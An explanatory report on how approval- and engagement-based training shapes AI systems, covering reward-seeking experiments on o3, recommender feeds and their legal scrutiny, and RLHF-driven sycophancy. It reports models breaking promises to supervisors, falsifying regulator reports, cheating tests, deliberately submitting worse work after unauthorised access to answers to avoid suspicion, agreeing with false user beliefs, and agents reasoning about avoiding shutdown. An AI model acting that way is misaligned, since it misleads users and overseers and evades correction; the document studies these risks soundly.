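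An agent might face permanent shutdown if humans disapprove of it, but have three possible lasting outcomes if they approve: continuing to work on the payment system, moving to another project or receiving wider permissions. If the agent cares mainly about where it ends up and values each outcome differently, shutdown ranks first in 6 of the 24 possible rankings. Approval is the better route in the other 18, or three quarters of them. If approval left 99 outcomes open, it would be the better route in 99% of rankings.

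The theorem concerns optimal behaviour across a collection of reward functions, not the goals that training produces. The figure of three in four treats all 24 assignments of rewards as equally likely, but training does not assign rewards at random. An agent rewarded for finishing a task and stopping may have no use for further options. Approval also does not always keep options open, since a satisfied developer may close the session. An agent that could prevent its own shutdown by other means would not need anyone's approval.

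In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) finds that if an agent's desires are random, rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires or allow more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. The preference for later choices gives some support to the argument about approval, but the preference for leaving less to chance may count against it. If a reviewer's answers are hard to predict, an agent could do better by avoiding the need to ask. Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

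Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) is somewhat more sympathetic. He thinks the claim that power is useful for many goals has some truth, but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For instance, if one reviewer could offer an agent access to the database and another could offer it access to the internet, which reviewer's approval is worth more depends on what the agent is trying to do. Tarsney considers the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A coding agent that a developer can stop with a keystroke is far from that position, so the claim is of little help in predicting whose approval the agent would seek, or how hard.

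### From an incentive to a learned habit

Even when a behaviour would be rewarded, training can discover this only if the system tries it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested how often the behaviour has to succeed before training picks it up. They trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game in which a familiar rule could stop working, then rewarded correct play using reinforcement learning that compared attempts in groups. When the right action was rare, the model in each run either learned it everywhere or never learned it. The expected number of groups containing a winning use of the action predicted which would happen. When that number was about 35, the two outcomes were equally likely.

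To apply this to steering, suppose an agent tries a misleading summary once in 10,000 attempts, the summary always wins approval, and training compares attempts in groups of 16. About one group in 625 would contain the summary, so 35 such groups would take roughly 22,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts. The real number could be very different, because the models tested had at most 85 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than commercial systems, and the threshold shifted with model size and training method. But the calculation shows how an agent can fail to learn from a real incentive in a short training run and learn from it in a longer one.

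How common a behaviour is at the start also matters in larger training efforts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a calculation from population genetics to predict how behaviours change during reinforcement learning, based on how often the model shows them beforehand and how much advantage the reward gives them. According to one of its equations, reward rises faster when attempts at the same task earn widely different rewards, and stops rising when they all earn the same, because there is then nothing to select. The developers fitted a single constant on one run, then predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. Their predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79.

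A behaviour can spread without having any advantage of its own. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that the reward does not target but that training selects anyway. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Leaving aside changes that occur in copying, the formula is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with fitness / average fitness,

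where reward plays the part of fitness. Suppose a model's more accurate answers also happen to be more deferential. Rewarding accuracy will then make the model more deferential, even if no one ever rewarded deference. The initial correlation between a trait and the reward tends to indicate the direction in which the trait will move. A user who meets the finished model might reasonably suspect that it had learned to seek her approval, when it had only acquired a manner that went along with correct answers.

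### Testing whether a model follows its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to tell whether a model produces good work for its own sake or for the reward. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores or monitors it, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is narrower than earning high rewards, which a model can do out of habit without any notion of a grader.

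The team, from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of a model read that the grader preferred one style of code while users preferred another. A second copy read the reverse. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

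grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the alternative.

If the first copy used double quotation marks 70% of the time and the second 30%, for example, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. The opposing preference is essential because in early trials, when the researchers described only one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please the user. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and give whatever answer it thought the testers wanted.

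To check the method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to flatter users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to flatter. They also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similar experiment on Kimi K2.5 produced a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had taken up cheating less thoroughly.

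The researchers mainly studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They tested versions saved at different points in a long reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. The model's preferences between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. So the training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

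They then replaced the question of style with one of honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, and then finds that it cannot complete the task without it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the accompanying paper, gives the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
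|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The late version broke promises at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The 9% is somewhat encouraging, but the honesty depended on that belief and might disappear without it. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports for a regulator, showed the same pattern.

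These results cover a narrow set of tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. They also come from versions that OpenAI had not safety-trained, so they do not show how its released models behave. Safety training may not be a complete solution. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically while the grader rewards good behaviour. Training against bad behaviour may then only teach the reward-seeker to predict more accurately what the grader rewards.

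### Why varied training may favour pleasing the grader

The growth of reward-seeking over o3's training needs an explanation, because the model could instead have learned a separate habit for each kind of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Finding out what the grader rewards and doing it is one such strategy.

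Training on more environments favours grader-pleasing over environment-specific tricks, roughly because a general strategy can be reinforced in every environment. A hypothetical training run has 10,000 groups of attempts, split evenly among its environments. Each trick works in only one environment, where it succeeds in one group in 20, while grader-pleasing succeeds in one group in 100 in every environment. With ten environments, each trick succeeds 50 times and grader-pleasing succeeds 100 times. With a thousand environments, each trick succeeds only 0.5 times on average, while grader-pleasing still succeeds 100 times. If a behaviour needs a few dozen successes to take hold, the tricks survive with ten environments but mostly disappear with a thousand.

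An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a simple mathematical model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it dominates. When both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary where it starts to dominate is nearly a straight line. Even if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it still dominates in the model once training is varied enough.

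Varied training would also favor doing the intended task well, since that too is a general strategy. Grader-pleasing has the advantage only where a model can score well without doing the intended task, as when tests are easy to fool. Variety may therefore help when graders are accurate but be a risk when they share the same weaknesses. Developers are unlikely to give up varied training to avoid this risk, because they want models that can do many things.

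### A grader is not an audience

The grader in the o3 experiments scored code automatically. Later versions of the model overruled users, among others, in the grader's favour. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model returns 4. A system like this has learned to look for whatever determines its reward, which under verifiable rewards may have nothing to do with human approval.

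A training signal can make human approval worth influencing when the grader is a person or imitates one. A reward-seeker that believed its reward depended on a reviewer's satisfaction would presumably try to satisfy the reviewer. Højmark and colleagues use a definition broad enough to include a monitor that watches a model after release, but their experiments did not set human reviewers against other parties. A habit learned on automatic graders might not carry over to people, or might do so only in settings that resemble the training tasks. Replacing people with automatic judges could reduce reviewers' workload, but it would not remove the incentive to please the judge.

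Even a system that seeks human approval may have reason to avoid human attention. The accompanying paper describes a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution than it could have, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." The best outcome for the model was that a grader scored it well and no one else looked closely, whereas a recommender trained on clicks gains nothing when a user looks away.

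## Recommender systems trained on engagement

A recommender system selects which posts, videos or products each person sees. Large social media platforms mostly train theirs on engagement, so a system's score depends directly on holding people's attention. These systems have been in use long enough for researchers, courts and regulators to examine their effects on users.

### From candidate posts to a feed

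A typical ranking system builds a feed in five steps:

1. It gathers candidate items, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers.
2. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to click, reply or share, and how long she will watch.
3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It puts the highest-scoring items at the top of the feed.
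5. The platform records what the user does and trains the next model on it.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of recommender systems trained on engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's system, according to a 2021 report, predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

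The predictions come from data, but the company chooses the weights. Suppose a platform has to decide between a travel video and a post by the user's cousin, and it scores only clicks and replies:

score = P(click) + w × P(reply)

| | Travel video | Cousin's post |
|---|---|---|
| P(click) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| P(reply) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Score when w = 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Score when w = 10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

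The order reverses once w exceeds 2.5, although neither the user nor the items have changed. Because the ranking doesn't account for the quality of the conversation, the larger weight favours the cousin's post whether it announces a wedding or insults relatives, as long as people are equally likely to reply.

The new weight also affects the next round of training, because the user can respond only to what she sees. The platform collects more data on how she replies to relatives and less on whether she would have enjoyed the video.

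### Facebook's change of goal in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands, even though this would probably reduce the time people spent on the site. For years Facebook had favoured material that people were likely to comment on, like or otherwise engage with. Fortune (2018) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, its co-founder, told his product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and aim for "more meaningful social interactions".

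The new goal was arguably closer to what people value, but a ranking system can't observe whether a conversation is meaningful. It still needs a proxy, such as comments between friends, and some of those comments will be quarrels. Facebook was in effect using Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the proxy.

Facebook users spent about 5% less time on the site in the last quarter of 2017, after adjustments that included changes to video recommendations. People associate the drop with the News Feed change announced in January 2018, and Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018) links it to the News Feed. But WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) points out that the data predate the announcement.

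The 5% drop in time spent on Facebook came to roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes out of about 43 for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Facebook's advertising revenue still grew by nearly 50% over the year, so a platform can apparently give up some of its users' attention without losing money, at least in the short run.

### Three possible effects

Engagement ranking could take more of people's time, favour content that they would not endorse on reflection, or change them so that they become easier to predict or engage. These effects can occur separately. For example, a feed of excellent documentaries might fill a user's evenings with viewing she is glad of, and a feed of irritating arguments might not change her tastes or opinions.

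The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others. Experiments on real platforms establish that ranking by engagement makes users spend more time on them. An audit of Twitter supports the claim that it also shows users content they don't endorse, but only for political tweets. The evidence that feeds change users in ways that suit the ranking system comes mainly from simulations.

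### More time on the platform

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one, with the newest posts first, during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. According to Milli and colleagues, people in Twitter's internal experiments also spent more time on the platform with its engagement-based ranking than with a chronological timeline.

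People may spend more time on the algorithmic feed because it is better, so the extra time is not necessarily a harm. On both platforms, the chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook it showed less uncivil content.

The experiment also doesn't show what people gave up for the extra time. In the earlier example, the users' attention was fixed, so every gain for the recommender took attention away from something else they valued. On a real platform, some of the extra time may come from sleep or work, and some from a rival app whose own ranking system was competing for it.

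### Content that users do not endorse

A click shows that something caught a person's attention, but the person may wish they had not seen it. Milli and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023 to compare what people engage with and what they say they want.

The researchers recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and its hostility towards the other side.

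The chronological timeline helps rule out that people see angry tweets only because they follow angry people. The questions about individual tweets test whether people prefer the angry ones.

The table shows how the engagement-based timeline differed from the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers varied within the chronological timeline. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a moderate one.

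| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers wanted such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Readers wanted such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall, so the audit doesn't support a general claim that the ranking overrode their wishes. But for political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection. The ranking amplified anger especially strongly in political tweets, by 0.75 standard deviations among authors and 0.37 among readers. Political tweets from the engagement-based timeline also gave readers a worse view of the other side.

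Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement-based timeline to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep people coming back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed. Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey.

The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of the same twenty or so, that the person had most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based timeline, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. Ranking by what people endorse can therefore leave out something else of value, such as contact with people who disagree.

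When two tweets tied on the reader's preference, the researchers put the less hostile one first. This small change seemed to help, greatly reducing hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better, since engagement ranking had selected about half of the tweets in this small pool.

The audit covers about two weeks on one platform, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They may also have tired of answering questions about twenty tweets. Survey fatigue affects platforms too, because giving a considered answer about what one wants to see takes attention, whereas clicks are a by-product of using the site. Platforms collect few such answers, so engagement remains the main target for ranking.

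### Changing users to suit the ranking system

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the second possibility. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A news recommender could cause it by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict, or by changing the interests of those who stay.

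The causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues can reveal an incentive to influence users, but a system may never learn to act on it. Krueger and colleagues show that whether it does can depend on the training method, even if the system is scored in the same way. In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a game against its past self. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers its score in the next by a full point. Agents given ordinary training that counted only the current round learned to defect, as the researchers intended.

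They then added *population-based training*, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Many agents now learned to cooperate. In this game, cooperation stands for any investment in a more rewarding future, including potentially harmful ones such as shaping users' tastes. Agents that had made this investment were more likely to be doing well when they were compared, so population-based training favoured a long-term strategy that the agents' own training did not reward.

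The researchers also simulated a news service. Showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, recommenders learned to predict clicks sooner, but they also changed readers' interests faster and further. In these simulations, the audience typically came to consist of a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training was linked to greater shifts only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit such shifts.

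Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into their simulation, so the results show only that a training method can make them larger. They also tested a remedy in which agents were repeatedly moved between copies of the environment, so that each agent's influence would benefit its successors rather than itself. This largely worked in the game but failed in the news service. Companies that test several feeds and keep the most engaging one select in a similar way, but a short test would probably miss influence that takes months to raise engagement.

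*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a short-sighted recommender, which maximizes immediate engagement, with a far-sighted one, which uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a series of choices. Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on far-sighted recommenders, but this experiment used simulated users.

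Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and users engaged more with items whose directions were closer to their own. All users' tastes started at around 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 degrees, and especially near 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. Users also tended to drift towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy.

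The researchers valued the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. They also trained a far-sighted recommender whose reward weighted all three values equally.

| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time (engagement) | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
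|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, rewarded on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary far-sighted recommender achieved the highest engagement, and a platform that measured only engagement would choose it. Yet the items it led users to choose were worth almost nothing by their original tastes. Counting the other two values in the reward largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' tastes, though less, so a recommender can influence tastes without planning ahead.

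Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which changing users' tastes would increase the recommender's reward, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. People's tastes also change without any recommender, often for good reasons, so a change in taste is not harmful in itself. At the time, no one had measured how much recommenders influence preferences in undesirable or manipulative ways in practice.

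### Attitudes in experiments on real feeds

The 2020 election experiments are the main evidence against large effects on users' attitudes. Moving people to a chronological feed changed what they saw and how long they stayed, but Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization (dislike of the other political side), measured between two weeks and three months after the change. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, related experiments that showed people less reshared content or less content from like-minded sources did not alter political attitudes either.

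Milli and colleagues cite studies of YouTube in which users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many of them had gone looking for such material. These findings complicate the popular story that recommendations lead people step by step to extreme videos.

The election experiments don't rule out every way engagement ranking could affect users. They changed the feeds of individual users, while everyone else kept posting for an audience that engagement ranking selected. If ranking affects attitudes mainly by leading people to write angrier posts, a participant with a chronological feed would still see those posts. Polarization is also only one way a user can change. Her taste in videos could narrow, and her clicks could become easier to predict, without any change in her politics.

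A later experiment did find an effect on attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers' software moved those posts within participants' feeds as they browsed. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes the result as evidence that ranking directly affects hostility between political groups.

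The two results are compatible. Switching to a chronological feed changes many kinds of content at once, and some of the effects may cancel out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted only hostile content. The Twitter audit found that engagement ranking amplifies hostile tweets, so the Piccardi result makes it more plausible that such ranking affects attitudes. But the researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary engagement ranking has the same effect, or that more hostile users are easier to engage.

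### Courts and regulators

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury awarded $6 million in damages over designs that kept users hooked (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July. The verdict concerns harm to one person and the design of the services as a whole, so we can't infer from it how much of the harm came from ranking.

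Other American cases ended without a verdict. In the largest, a trial over teenage social media addiction, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A settlement does not establish that the claims were true.

European Union regulators have targeted ranking more directly. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke this law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains the Commission's concern that infinite scroll, by constantly supplying new videos, could put people into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested that TikTok disable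 infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender system.

In a further preliminary finding, on 6 November 2026, the Commission addressed the recommender behind TikTok's "For You" feed. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which the Commission considers harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

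*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains the legal basis for the European Commission's case against TikTok. The Commission believes TikTok did not properly assess the risks of its recommender or take effective measures against them. Regulators can reach that conclusion without measuring how much the feed has changed any user. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its annual revenue.

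The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' explicit preferences (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). This would replace one proxy with another, much as Milli and colleagues did when they ranked tweets by what people said they wanted. It would also depend on users making the effort to state their preferences. TikTok already has a "not interested" button, but the Commission says it does little to reduce how often harmful content appears.

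## Why assistants trained on approval learn to agree

A recommender chooses among existing posts, but an assistant such as ChatGPT writes its own answers, so training it on approval can change what it tells people. Suppose the developer with the broken payment form tells an assistant that the database must be at fault, when the error is in the form. The assistant can agree and suggest database repairs, or it can correct her. If the people whose ratings train it tend to prefer answers that agree, it may learn to agree with users who are wrong.

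Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace this effect from raters' choices through the reward model to the assistant's behaviour. They study one form of sycophancy, in which an answer endorses a false belief the user has stated or implied. This definition leaves out flattery and undeserved praise but makes the behaviour easier to count.

### From raters' choices to the reward

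A reward model learns from pairs of answers, and it can learn to favour agreement only from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing answer and convert it into log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). They call the average of these log-odds over all such pairs the bias statistic, B.

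The standard assumption about how scores relate to choices is that the log-odds of raters choosing one answer over another equal the difference between the two answers' scores. If raters' choices fit that assumption, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when B is positive. If the fit is imperfect, agreeing answers still get a higher average reward when B is positive and large enough to outweigh the error. Even if raters choose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time, it scores 0.2 points higher.

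The share of comparisons that the agreeing answer wins does not determine B. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the correction is so clear that 99% choose it. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, yet B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so the reward favours correction on average.

Raters might favour agreement because it feels more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they might share the user's mistaken belief and choose the answer that matches it. Shared mistakes should be most common when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that independent raters would produce less sycophantic models, but they do not test this.

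A thumbs-up button in a chat product may reward agreement because users judge the answers to their own questions. A developer who blames the database for a problem will probably find an answer that agrees more convincing than a colleague would. Independent raters would reduce this bias, but they would help less with misconceptions that most people share.

### From the reward to behaviour

In the idealized form of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training reweights the answers that the model already gives:

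π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the user's prompt and y is a possible answer. π_base(y | x) is the probability that the model gives this answer before RLHF, and π_β(y | x) is the probability after it. r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer. β is the optimization strength, which is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. Z(x) is the average of e^(β r(x, y)) over the original model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

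Suppose that 30% of the original model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and that every agreeing answer earns one more reward point than every correcting answer. Setting the scores at 1 and 0 gives

share of answers that agree = 0.3e^β / (0.3e^β + 0.7).

At β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to about 54%. At β = 2, it reaches about 76% with the same raters and reward model. A smaller bias can have the same effect at a higher β. A lead of only 0.2 points raises agreement to 54% at β = 5.

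Shapira and colleagues also prove a general result for any measurable feature g of an answer:

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the feature and the exponentiated reward rise and fall together across the original model's answers. If g is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, then at β = 1 the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (e − 1), or about 0.36, and Z is about 1.52. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.24, the rise from 30% to 54%. The equation has the same form as the Price equation, applied here to traits that spread during training, with e^(βr) as fitness.

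The product of the two shares, here 0.3 × 0.7, is largest when the model is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them. If only 1% of its answers had agreed at the start, β = 1 would have raised that to 2.7%. A biased reward therefore has much less effect on a model that consistently gives the right answer, whatever the user believes.

Because the reward appears in an exponent, the highest-scoring answers count for more as optimization gets stronger (larger β). Answers that correct the user might score better on average, while a few unusually charming answers that agree score best. Weak optimization would then reduce sycophancy and strong optimization could increase it, so the results of a short training run might be falsely reassuring about a longer one.

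Choosing the best of several drafts has a similar effect without further training. In the worked case, the highest-scoring of N drafts agrees with the user unless all N correct her, which happens with probability 0.7^N. With four drafts, 76% of the chosen answers agree.

### A penalty for agreement

To cancel this effect, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

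λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)).

The average of e^(βr) is m₁ among the original model's agreeing answers and m₀ among its correcting answers. In the worked case, m₁ is e^β and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is one point at any optimization strength. Both kinds of answer then score 0, and the share that agrees returns to 30%.

This penalty stays closer to what ordinary RLHF would have produced than any other way of keeping agreement from rising. Training can still favour a clear correction over a muddled one, because the penalty applies to neither. But it only prevents an increase, so the assistant still endorses the false belief in three out of ten answers.

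The penalty also requires a program that can detect agreement and determine when the user is wrong. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work that subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and then selected the highest-scoring of several drafts, which made the selected drafts less sycophantic.

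### When approval favours correction

The same researchers measured how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions from public tests. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others she challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, scored them with public reward models, and compared the average scores.

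Correcting the user earned the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing did so on roughly 30% to 40%. Agreeing earned the higher reward slightly more often with the challenge than with the tentative suggestion.

The researchers then had a model write several drafts for each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more drafts made the answers more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. Training on approval can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the question.

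The model was nonetheless more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts after RLHF than before it. This can happen even if most prompts favour correction, because large shifts on a minority of prompts can outweigh small ones elsewhere. The 128 answers per prompt came from instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what a model would write without those instructions.

### Preference data, AI judges and user profiles

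In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta looked for the bias in three public datasets of human choices between answers. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

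| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them. But they also think sound judgements could do harm. If users are usually right, raters will usually reward agreement for good reasons, and a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general.

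Chatbot Arena differs noticeably from the other datasets on invalid moral claims. Its voters are users of an open platform who pick the answer they personally prefer, which fits the conjecture about people judging answers to their own questions. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the conjecture is right.

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for using feedback from explicit rules or AI judges, which would avoid inheriting raters' biases. But the Meta experiments suggest that AI judges can introduce their own bias. In those experiments, a language model wrote grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and its instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

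After 1,000 steps of training under instructions of this kind, a small language model agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts. The rate was 36.9% after training under instructions to favor the opposite values, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

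Agreement can also increase after training. Many assistants add a profile of the user, or text from earlier conversations, to each new question. Across 14 models, a profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points when it came directly before the question. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. The profiles and questions were synthetic, and the rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

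### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users and also validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

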